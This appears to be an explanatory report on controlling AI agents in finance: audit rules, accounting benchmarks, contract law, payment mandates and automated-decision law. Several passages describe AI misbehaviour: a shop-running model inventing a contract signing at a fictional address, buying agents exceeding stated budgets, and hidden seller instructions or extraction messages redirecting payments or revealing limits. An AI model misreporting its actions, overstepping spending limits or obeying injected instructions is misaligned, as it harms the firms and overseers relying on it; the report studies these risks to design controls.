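The release of funds comes last because the firm loses control at that point. Xu and colleagues offer some support for giving so much weight to reversibility. When they removed it from their risk score for agents' actions, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.948 to 0.751, a larger drop than when they removed the measure of how far damage could spread or the measure of uncertainty. However, their formula multiplies the rest of the score by irreversibility, which partly explains the larger drop.

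### The rules that already apply

US securities law does not require a person to approve every entry. The Securities Exchange Act requires listed companies to have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A policy that lets software post depreciation each month is a general authorisation, and approval of an individual entry before it is posted is a specific one. A company can therefore choose which entries to hold for approval, but it needs to be able to show that someone with the authority to do so gave the agent its permissions.

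Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires managers to assess each year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. At many larger companies, the auditor must give an opinion too. Managers cannot call the controls effective if there is a material weakness, meaning a shortcoming that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. A material weakness can exist even if no misstatement has happened. For example, a company whose AI agent posted 50,000 correct entries last year could still have one if nothing would have stopped the agent from posting a very large wrong entry.

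An agent is awkward to rely on for this test. Under AS 2201, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control can in some cases carry the result forward to later years. This is allowed only if the program has not changed and the company's controls over program changes work. The reasoning is that a program that calculated depreciation correctly last year will do so again this year. An agent built on a language model may treat two identical invoices differently, and its vendor may update the model after the company has tested it. It is safer to let the agent propose entries and have fixed software or a person perform the controls on which the company relies.

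Another PCAOB standard, AS 2401, deals with fraud. It requires auditors to test journal entries, because managers can override controls that otherwise work well. The standard describes features that fraudulent entries often share:

- They use unrelated, unusual or seldom-used accounts.
- Someone who does not normally make entries has made them.
- They come at the end of the period or after the close, with little or no explanation.
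- They contain round numbers or a consistent final digit.

Some of these signs disappear when an agent does the posting. If every entry carries the agent's user name, one that the finance director requested at midnight looks like any other. A language model can also write a plausible explanation for any entry, so auditors can no longer rely on blank description fields to detect fraud. The company can keep the evidence by recording who or what requested each entry, so that auditors can search for unusual requesters as well as unusual accounts.

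Auditors must also ask people involved in financial reporting about inappropriate or unusual entries. At WorldCom, the telephone company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2002, some staff accountants objected to moving network costs out of expenses but still booked the entries. An agent that follows the finance director's instructions might post the same entries in seconds without objecting, and the auditor would have one fewer person to interview who had doubts about them. This is a good reason to have a person approve late adjustments, even where agents make fewer mistakes than accountants.

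Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, which the SEC's staff issued in 1999, affects the choice of approval limits. Accountants often treat an error below 5 per cent of profit as immaterial. The staff accepted such a percentage as a first step but warned against relying on it alone. For example, a company with 20 million shares might earn $9.8 million, or 49 cents a share, when analysts expected 50 cents. If its AI agent leaves out accrued costs worth $200,000 after tax, the company reports $10 million, or 50 cents a share. The error is about 2 per cent of profit, but it hides a failure to meet expectations, which the bulletin lists among the circumstances that can make a small error material. Others include turning a loss into a profit, keeping the company within the terms of a loan and increasing managers' pay.

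An approval gate set at 5 per cent of profit would let that omission through. The company could add triggers for entries that move the result across a forecast, a loan condition or a bonus target. But the gate covers only entries the agent proposes, so someone also has to compare the month's accruals with those of earlier months to catch costs it leaves out. The bulletin tells companies to consider errors together as well as separately, which matters when an agent repeats a small error.

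None of these rules mentions AI agents. In July 2024 the PCAOB's staff published an update on its discussions with audit firms and companies about generative AI. At the time, the firms used it mostly for administration and research, and they stressed that people had to supervise it. The update created no requirements and barely covers agents that post entries by themselves.

### How well AI systems keep books

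In 2025 Penrose, an accounting software vendor, ran one of the first long tests of language models on accounting work. Its AccountingBench gave the models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and compared their results with a certified public accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 per cent of the accountant's after the first month. Errors then built up until overall balances were off by more than 15 per cent, or about half a million dollars.

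Errors build up in bookkeeping because each month starts from the last month's closing balances and because past entries serve as precedents. A model that books a software subscription to the wrong account in January may refer to that entry in February and repeat the mistake. A firm that tried such an agent for only one month would have seen its most accurate results. Penrose tested only one company's books, used models that have since been replaced, and had a commercial interest in showing that general models need specialised accounting software around them.

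Newer models are better in some respects but still unreliable. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks in ten invented companies. The models had to find the relevant files, an average of 7.5 per task, and then reconcile accounts, post transactions, explain variances or calculate accruals. Accountants wrote the tasks and about 14 marking criteria for each. Another language model marked the work and agreed with the accountants 97 per cent of the time.

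In July the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 per cent of the criteria. Each model attempted each task eight times. No model got more than 2.6 per cent of the tasks entirely right on all eight attempts, and for 58 per cent of the tasks, no model succeeded on any attempt. Complete success is much rarer than partial success partly because a single error is enough to fail a task. An agent that met each of 14 criteria 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete only 49 per cent of tasks without a mistake. An average score is therefore a poor guide to how many finished jobs an accountant could accept without correction.

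Scores have risen since. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* with 71.5 per cent. By then Mercor, which built the test with the finance software company Ramp, had cut it to 100 tasks and changed how it averages attempts, so this figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents "cannot yet reliably close the books".

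These tests probably understate how well agents do on ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which three earlier models had scored badly. They also left out tasks that call for asking a colleague a question, as well as consolidation and work in several currencies. Mercor sells data for training AI models, so it too gains from showing that models still have something to learn. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026), a software vendor's own test on short accounting tasks, gave a score of 83.2 per cent to Claude Fable 5. A firm should expect an agent to do worse on a whole month-end close than on separate questions.

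Reasoning errors made up between 59 and 79 per cent of the failures that Benchek and colleagues classified for the top three models in July, depending on the model. The models rarely failed because they could not operate the software. In one reasoning error, Claude Fable 5 took a programme director's report for a donor's written authorisation and released a restricted balance of $15,000. The amount was right and the document existed, so an approver would have caught the mistake only by opening the document and noticing who had written it.

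In another case, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reconciled a law firm's records of costs paid on behalf of clients. Both the detailed ledger and the main account showed zero. The model suggested relabelling three transactions worth $2,950 but concluded that no amount in the main ledger had to change. But the firm had recorded $23,500 of outside lawyers' fees as its own expenses when they belonged in the account for client costs. The two records agreed because both left out these fees. An approval gate that releases any entry whose reconciliation balances would have let this error through.

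All nine models scored lowest on schedules and accruals, though one scored equally low in another category. Claude Fable 5 met 51 per cent of the criteria there and 58.6 per cent in data entry. This is consistent with ranking estimates higher in the order of approval, though the difference is modest. With the same spending limit, models also tended to score worse on the tasks where they did the most processing, probably because these were harder. A firm could therefore send an entry to a person when the agent took unusually long to prepare it.

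*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on invented bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts. The models had to write journal entries, cite the supporting documents for each, and then produce a balance sheet. The best model's balance sheet was exactly correct in 46 per cent of cases. On a smaller set of records, 52 per cent of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, and telling the model to take more care over citations lowered this by only 1.4 percentage points. An approver who trusts a citation because the figure looks right would therefore often be relying on the wrong documents.

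Some of the models were much better at writing entries than at adding them up. DeepSeek Chat's balance sheets were right 47.3 per cent of the time when software totalled its entries, but only 6.7 per cent of the time when the model totalled them itself. Firms can avoid that problem by leaving the totals to the ledger software.

Tumpati and colleagues then used software to show three models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own entries. Accuracy rose by 30 to 33 percentage points, but the smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at reporting contradictions between the source documents. If a firm instructs its agent to keep trying until the books balance, the agent may balance them without reporting such a contradiction. The firm would do better to let the agent stop and hand an unexplained difference to an accountant.

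These studies test models working alone, which is not how most firms would use them. Murray (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes research by Choi of Stanford and Xie of MIT in which accountants who used generative AI supported more clients and closed the books faster. That result is compatible with the poor test scores, because a draft that is 70 per cent right can still save time for an accountant who finishes it, although it can cause trouble if left unfinished.

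### When one agent checks another

Separation of duties means dividing a transaction among several people so that no one person can make a mistake or commit fraud and then conceal it. Firms usually have different people authorise a transaction, record it and handle the money. The internal control framework of COSO, a group of US accounting and finance associations, includes this principle, and most US companies use the framework for section 404. Under the framework, companies should use alternative controls where dividing duties is impractical.

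Two AI agents with different names do not necessarily meet that aim. Let e be the share of entries that the first agent gets wrong, s the share of those errors that the second agent would always miss because it has the same weakness, and m the share of the remaining errors that it misses. The share of entries still wrong after the check is

e × [s + (1 − s) × m].

With e at 2 per cent and m at 10 per cent, two agents with no shared weaknesses would leave 20 wrong entries in 10,000. If half the errors came from a weakness both agents shared, they would leave 110. The firm would learn little about this from the second agent's approval rate, because that agent would approve the shared errors as if they were correct entries.

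Using models from different companies helps only to a limited extent, because they can make the same mistakes. In the test by Benchek and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Muse Spark 1.1 both posted an incorrect cost variance that they had taken from the same source. On another task, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole company. There is some benefit, since Muse Spark 1.1 solved 18 tasks at least once that Claude Fable 5 never solved, and the reverse was true of 16. But the study did not test whether the models could spot each other's mistakes, which is different from solving a task.

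Giving the second agent different evidence is likely to help more than using a different model. If the first agent reads the amount from an invoice, the second can compare it with the purchase order and the warehouse's delivery record. If the second agent reads only the invoice, it may make the same mistake as the first, and a fraudster's instruction hidden in the document ("this supplier is pre-approved") would reach both. For simple matches like this, fixed software is often a better checker than another language model because the firm can predict what it will do.

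Better models cannot prevent fraud by someone who controls the agents' instructions. A systems administrator who can rewrite the instructions of both agents can make the preparing agent create a false supplier and the checking agent approve it. One person then controls the whole transaction, which separation of duties should prevent. The firm therefore has to ensure that whoever can change the preparing agent cannot change the checking agent or the payment limits. The agents also need separate credentials, and the preparing agent should have no access to the release function. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording how agents connect, which of them may delegate what, and how credentials pass between them. An auditor would need that record to determine whether duties are actually separated.

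So a second agent can be a useful control over accidental errors in routine entries. Overrides, new bank details and large payments still need a person, because there the firm is also guarding against someone who may have tampered with the agents.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

Two people can fail in the same way as two agents. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. The Financial Times reported the error in an article that The Irish Times also ran, as *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025).

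The incident began in mid-March, when a sanctions check blocked four transactions totalling $280 bound for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used backup screen. Its amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but did not. The report does not explain how the zeros turned $280 into a figure beginning with 81.

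A second employee, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error and approved it for processing at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after the transaction posted, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later and told the Federal Reserve and the OCC about it.

The bank could reverse the credit because no money had left. It did not confirm the amount of the 2024 credit (Estrada, 2025, *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*). In a statement to Fortune, it described an input error "between two Citi ledger accounts" and argued that a payment of that size could not have gone out (quoted in Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). That is easy to believe of a sum about 540 times the bank's market value. But the same controls might not stop an error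 that turned $28,000 into $280,000, because it would look like an ordinary payment. In 2020, the bank mistakenly sent $900 million to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, and that money did reach outsiders.

Citigroup has made other errors like this credit. It had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, after 13 the year before, according to an internal report seen by the Financial Times. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the funds. Banks do not have to report these to regulators, so nobody can say how Citigroup compares with its competitors, but former regulators and risk managers told the newspaper that near misses this large were unusual.

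The bank had followed maker-checker, but the employee who caught the error was looking at account balances, where $81 trillion stood out for a different reason than it would have on the payment screen. Citigroup concluded that it should keep replacing manual processes and automating its controls. If it automated only the typing, an AI agent would encounter the same 15 zeros and might also fail to delete them. The bank had the original instruction for $280 on file, so a few lines of software could have compared the two amounts before anyone had to approve the entry.

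## Contractual commitments

Citigroup could reverse its $81 trillion credit because the money never left its own ledger. A contract gives an outside party rights against the firm that no accounting entry can cancel. If an AI agent emails a supplier to accept three years of market data at $40,000 a year, the firm may owe $120,000 before anyone posts an entry or releases a payment.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) distinguishes software that takes part in finance from software that only assists by whether it can create obligations. Approval rules can use the same test, though a bot that only answers questions can still cost its owner money, as happened to Air Canada.

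### When an automated act binds the firm

A US firm can be bound by a contract that no person reviewed. Forty-nine states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. Section 14, which the Minnesota Legislature enacted as *325L.14 Automated Transactions*, allows the electronic agents of two parties to form a contract even if nobody knew what the agents did or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract, for example when a borrower clicks "I agree" on a lender's website. According to the drafters' comments, the necessary intention comes from programming the machine and putting it to use.

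Section 101(h) of the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 (15 U.S.C. § 7001(h); U.S. Code, 2004) has a similar rule, but it also requires that the electronic agent's action be legally attributable to the person whom the contract would bind. E-SIGN leaves the test for attribution to other law. UETA's comments treat software as a tool, so a purchase order that a firm's computer issues by itself is the firm's own act. UETA's drafters had in mind software that stays within its preset programming, but they foresaw autonomous programs and expected courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. A court would therefore probably treat the actions of an agent built on a language model as the firm's own.

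Both statutes remove only one objection to a contract. The parties must still have agreed on its terms, and a court can still set it aside for fraud or mistake. Under UETA, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 while dealing with a firm's software can cancel if the software gave her no chance to correct the error, provided she acts promptly, returns what she received and takes no benefit from it. A firm whose own agent makes the same error has no such right and must rely on the general law of mistake.

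Outside the United States, countries can draw on the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission adopted in 2024 and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has no force until a country enacts it. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they don't, an action is attributed to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide lists factors that may identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controls its settings and who benefits. A bank that runs a supplier's AI agent to buy office services will usually meet these criteria better than the supplier.

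Under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If an agent orders 5,000 software licences for a firm that the seller knows has 90 employees, the firm could probably refuse the order. If the agent orders 110 licences instead of 90, the firm would be bound, because the seller might think the firm was about to hire. The Commonwealth's 2025 model law also covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal.

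### Limits that the other party cannot see

Suppose a firm allows its AI purchasing agent to commit up to $10,000 and requires a manager to approve anything larger. The approval check fails, and the agent accepts a $40,000 contract. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a firm must honour a deal that its representative wasn't authorised to make if the firm's own conduct led the other party to reasonably believe the representative was authorised. This firm gave the agent a company email address, let it negotiate and paid for its earlier orders. The supplier had no way to know about the $10,000 limit, so the firm will probably have to pay.

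The doctrine concerns people and organisations. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot be an agent in the legal sense, and UNCITRAL's guide leaves the law of agency as it is. A court could still reach the same result by treating the AI agent's email as the firm's own message and asking what a reasonable supplier would have understood by it. This might be harsher on the firm. A human buyer cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it, because the supplier's belief must come from the employer's conduct. But if the AI agent's emails are the firm's own statements, "I am authorised to agree this" might be enough.

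On its own, an internal approval rule protects the firm only if it stops the message that would commit the firm from going out. To limit what a supplier can claim afterwards, the firm has to tell the supplier about the rule. A framework contract could provide that orders above $10,000 bind the firm only with a purchase order signed by a named manager. A line at the foot of an email is weaker, because the supplier can argue that nobody reads email footers. The firm also has to follow its own rule. If it pays three large orders without the signature, the supplier can reasonably conclude that the signature no longer matters. If the firm discovers an unauthorised contract and keeps using the service, it has probably approved the contract by its conduct.

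In its guide, UNCITRAL encourages firms to write terms for automated dealings in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set of standard terms for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them when the May draft came out.

### Whose knowledge counts, and whose promise

The leading case on contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. The program's developer had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when it lacked enough market data to set one. In April 2017 Quoine failed to update part of its system, the exchange stopped receiving outside prices and most offers disappeared. The platform then classified some customers who had borrowed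 to trade as short of collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price left, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, some 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether. Quoine reversed the trades the next day.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because B2C2 knew, or should have known, that nobody would knowingly pay such a price. A program has no knowledge, so the court had to decide whose knowledge mattered. The majority looked at what the programmer knew and believed when he wrote the program, and at anything he learned before the trades. He had set the price to protect B2C2, without expecting to exploit anyone's error, so the trades stood and Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. The majority also thought that the borrowers were mistaken about how the platform would work rather than about the price. Lord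 Mance, dissenting, would have asked whether an honest trader who learned of the trades would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2 would have lost under that test.

The court was dealing with deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. It did not decide whose knowledge counts when a language model sets the price, for example that of the employee who wrote the agent's instructions or the vendor who trained the model. UNCITRAL's working group considered a rule that would determine a party's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the question to judges. If a person approves the trade, a court would probably consider her knowledge too, and an approver who accepts 250 times the market price will find it hard to argue that she did not notice anything wrong.

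B2C2's programmer could explain in court why he chose the number 10. A firm that uses a hosted model may have no such witness, and Han warns that fixing the model's version does not preserve everything that shaped its output. The firm should at least keep a record of the instructions and prices the agent received.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the airline liable for incorrect information its chatbot gave a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it also linked to a page on the airline's website that ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. It rejected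 the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, which compensates someone for relying on a careless false statement. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract to sell a cheaper ticket. Air Canada mentioned its terms but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. A different company might have shown that its terms clearly overrode the chatbot, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

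In a Chinese case reported in January 2026, a general AI assistant gave a user wrong information about a university, insisted that it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was not. He sued the company behind it, and the Hangzhou Internet Court held that the assistant could not make a legal promise of its own and that the company had not used it to express the company's intentions. The setting may explain why the outcome differed from Air Canada's case, in which the airline had put a chatbot on its own website to tell customers about its fares. A bank's chatbot that promises to refund a fee is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot than to a general assistant offering money in an argument, so the bank should hold refund promises above its limits for approval even if the chatbot has no access to payments.

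### Locating the commitment in an email exchange

A firm that requires approval only when someone signs the final document may act too late, because in ordinary contract law the other party can create a contract by accepting an offer. The table follows an agent negotiating for market data.

| Message | Usual legal effect |
|---|---|
| Agent: "What would 50 users cost?" | An enquiry, which binds nobody |
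| Supplier: "$40,000 a year for three years, open until Friday" | An offer, which the firm can accept |
| Agent: "We will take it at $36,000" | A counter-offer, which the supplier can accept |
| Supplier: "Agreed, paperwork to follow" | Acceptance, which probably completes the contract |
| Both sign the document | A record of the contract they already have |

A human should approve the third message, the counter-offer, before the agent sends it. Once it is sent, the supplier can bind the firm with a one-word reply. UETA treats that reply as received when it enters the firm's email system, even if nobody reads it. The firm may be able to withdraw the counter-offer, but it would have to notice the mistake and write to the supplier before the supplier accepts, and another AI agent could accept in seconds.

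In *Philadelphia Insurance Indemnity Co. v. Kendall* (2021), a New York appeals court enforced a $400,000 settlement that lawyers had agreed to by email. After the agreement, the claimant learned that an arbitrator had already awarded $975,000, and the claimant refused to sign the formal release. The court held that the emails had settled the matter, and that it made no difference whether a lawyer had typed the name at the bottom or the email software had added it.

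A firm can postpone the commitment by stating from the start that nothing binds it until a named person signs. Fixed software should add that statement to each message, since the agent might leave it out. The statement does not fully protect the firm, because using the data before signing may count as accepting the terms by conduct.

Holding every message for approval would make the negotiation very slow. The approver could instead authorise the agent in advance to offer this supplier up to $38,000 a year for three years, on the firm's standard terms. That still counts as prior approval if she has read those terms and would accept the worst deal within the range. An instruction to "get the best price you can" gives her nothing specific to approve.

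### Rules for delegated authority

Most firms already set out their managers' delegated authority for contracts in a table. A manager with a $10,000 limit also knows from experience to ask a lawyer about a strange clause, but an AI agent needs explicit rules for this. Deloitte's *From AI autonomy to accountable action* warns that an agent negotiating terms in financial services could expose the business to unfavourable commitments, and advises firms to decide before deployment which actions need approval. The limits below are illustrative.

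| Term | The agent may commit alone if | Otherwise, approval by |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The firm would owe $10,000 or less before it could leave | Budget holder |
| Duration | The contract lasts 12 months or less | Budget holder |
| Renewal | It ends unless the firm renews it | Budget holder |
| Indemnities | The firm gives none | Lawyer |
| Exclusivity | The firm may still use competitors | Head of the business line |
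| Non-standard terms | The text matches an approved template | Lawyer |
| New counterparty | The supplier has passed the firm's checks | Purchasing manager |

The agent must satisfy every row to proceed alone. A firm that looked only at value would badly misclassify some contracts. An online service for sharing documents might cost $250 a month, or $3,000 a year. Its terms might require the customer to indemnify the supplier, which means covering the supplier's losses, without limit, from any claim over the documents the customer uploads. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a leak of customer files leads to a $5 million claim, the indemnity has an expected cost of $5,000, more than the service itself. Under a $10,000 limit alone, the agent could still sign this contract without approval, but it would need approval to order $12,000 of office chairs that the shop will take back within 30 days.

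The listed price can also understate the commitment. A three-year subscription at $900 a month commits the firm to $32,400. If it renews automatically for a year unless the firm gives 60 days' notice, an agent that does nothing commits the firm to another $10,800. An approval gate can only stop messages the agent tries to send, so it can't catch a missed cancellation notice. Someone should therefore receive a reminder well before the notice date.

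Letting the agent decide whether a contract contains an indemnity would be risky, since the supplier may call it something else or put it in a linked document. Fixed software can compare the whole text with an approved template and hold anything that differs. This also catches harmful clauses that nobody thought to list. It works best when the firm has a framework contract with each regular supplier, so that the agent's orders change only the product, price and quantity. On an ordinary website, the agent accepts whatever terms the seller has linked to the "I agree" box, and the seller may have changed them since a lawyer last read them.

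### Experiments in which agents negotiated or bought

In early 2025 Anthropic and the safety company Andon Labs let a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers by message. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), it ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. It also claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the fictional address of the family in *The Simpsons*, to sign a contract. An approver who saw only the model's account could have approved a contract based on a signing that never happened.

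Anthropic later added better tools and a second agent in the role of chief executive. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents responded enthusiastically. A colleague then pointed out that the United States has banned trading in onion futures since 1958. The second agent had the authority to refuse but, like the first, apparently did not recognise the legal problem.

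In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and had Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for them. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees for approval. In parallel runs, people with a stronger model tended to get better prices, but those with a weaker one did not seem to notice their disadvantage. An approver may also fail to notice a worse price, because $65 for a used bicycle looks reasonable unless she knows that another agent would have paid $38.

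*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated negotiations between pairs of models over 100 real consumer products, with the buyer's budget ranging from well above the retail price to below the wholesale cost. Some buying agents agreed to pay more than the budget stated in their instructions. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as quality. With GPT-4o and some smaller models, instructions hidden in a seller's messages could redirect all payments to that seller, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them.

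Instructions can also determine the result of a negotiation when the agents use the same model. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between those agents. Warm agents did better on every main measure, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants attacked the other agent with messages designed to make it reveal its limits. A firm that writes its lowest acceptable price into an agent's instructions should assume that the other side may extract it.

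These studies used small sums or invented markets, and most of the models are now out of date. They still add to the case for enforcing budgets in separate software. None of them measured how many bad deals a human approver would have stopped.

### What a shopping mandate approves

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal. It uses mandates, digital records that a user signs with a cryptographic key so that others can check who agreed to what. In the launch version, a user who is present signs a Cart Mandate listing the exact items and price. A user who will be absent signs an Intent Mandate, such as "buy two tickets for this concert when they go on sale, for up to $200 each", and the agent buys the tickets later. A third record, the Payment Mandate, is used to inform the card network that an agent was involved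 and whether the user was present.

A Cart Mandate is prior approval of a purchase if the user reads it. An Intent Mandate is normally delegated authority, because the specific purchase does not exist yet when the user signs. The difference narrows as the Intent Mandate becomes more specific. If it names one seller, one model of headphones, a maximum price and a date, the agent has little left to decide. If it only says to buy "market data for under $5,000", the agent chooses the supplier and the contract terms. A firm should treat that mandate as a limit in its table of delegated authority and apply the other rows too, because a price cap does not stop the agent from accepting an indemnity in the seller's terms.

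The signature proves that someone used the key and that nobody has altered the record since. It can help settle who pays for a mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum applies existing statutes such as UETA to that question. If the user allowed $200 and the agent paid $350, the record shows that the agent exceeded the limit. But if the agent bought the wrong seats for $190, both sides may claim that the mandate supports them.

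An agent may also need more than the user's permission. In March 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a federal judge in California provisionally barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. She found that Amazon would probably succeed in showing that the agent needed Amazon's authorisation as well as the customer's. An appeals court then put the order on hold.

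### Securities orders, which no person can approve one by one

A broker's software can send thousands of orders in a second, and each becomes a binding trade as soon as the exchange finds a match. A person who approved them individually would still be reading the first when the price had changed. Since 2010, SEC Rule 15c3-5 has instead required brokers with direct access to a US market to check orders automatically before they go out. The checks must:

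- block orders that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit
- reject orders that appear wrong because of their price or size, or because they duplicate others
- stop orders that break rules which apply before a trade, or that come from people without permission to trade

With few exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these controls, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply. People therefore approve the limits and the software rather than individual orders. The rule predates trading agents built on language models but suits them well. If an agent tries to buy 100,000 shares at $50 and the limit is $1 million per order, a separate program rejects the $5 million order without having to evaluate the agent's reasons.

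Knight Capital, then one of the largest US stock traders, eventually lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading without effective limits. Before 1 August 2012, it installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed its customers' orders, but a technician missed the eighth. That server still held an old function that no longer tracked how much of an order had been completed. When 212 small customer orders reached it on the morning of 1 August, it kept sending more orders to fill them, and Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In 2013, Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

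Approving the 212 orders would not have helped, because the customers' orders were correct. A second person checking the installation might have found the eighth server, but Knight had no written procedure that required this check. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares ended up, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. Its systems also sent 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as warnings, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After trading started, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers run the old function too. An automatic limit could have stopped the orders before anyone found the cause.

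## Decisions about customers: credit, insurance and access to accounts

Automatic limits suit share orders because the possible loss grows with the size of the order. They help much less with decisions about customers, where a decision over a tiny sum can cause serious harm. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a mobile phone operator that refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk.

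The law can protect customers by requiring a person to approve a decision before it takes effect, by making the firm explain the decision, or by letting customers appeal to a person afterwards. The EU, Britain and the United States combine these protections differently, and none requires a person to approve every refusal of credit.

### The EU's ban on purely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Customers do not have to invoke the right. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle.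 It has three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards.
- The customer has given explicit consent.

Under each exception, the customer must be able to have a person review the decision, give her side and contest the result. A bank that qualifies for an exception can therefore let an AI agent refuse a loan without prior human approval, as long as a person reviews the refusal when the customer asks. Otherwise, a person must take a real part in the decision before the bank issues it.

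A lender can't easily be sure that it qualifies. A bank could argue that it needs automation to answer thousands of online applications within minutes, but an applicant could reply that banks lent money before computers existed. Consent must be freely given, so a bank that offers no other way to apply can't rely on it with much confidence. Article 22 protects only people, so the bakery in the earlier examples has no rights under it if it is a company, but a baker who trades in her own name does.

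The European Commission proposed a looser version of Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would replace a prohibition with a conditional permission and relax the test of contractual necessity. The change may not survive, because EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to have dropped it. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that the European Parliament still had to settle its own. The existing Article 22 applies until the two agree.

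### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for a lender to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk send out refusals that software has in effect already decided. SCHUFA is a German agency that sells lenders scores predicting how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weighting secret and maintained that the lenders made the actual decisions.

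The CJEU held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. The judges also worried that the applicant would otherwise be unable to get an explanation, because the agency would not have to explain a decision it had not made and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

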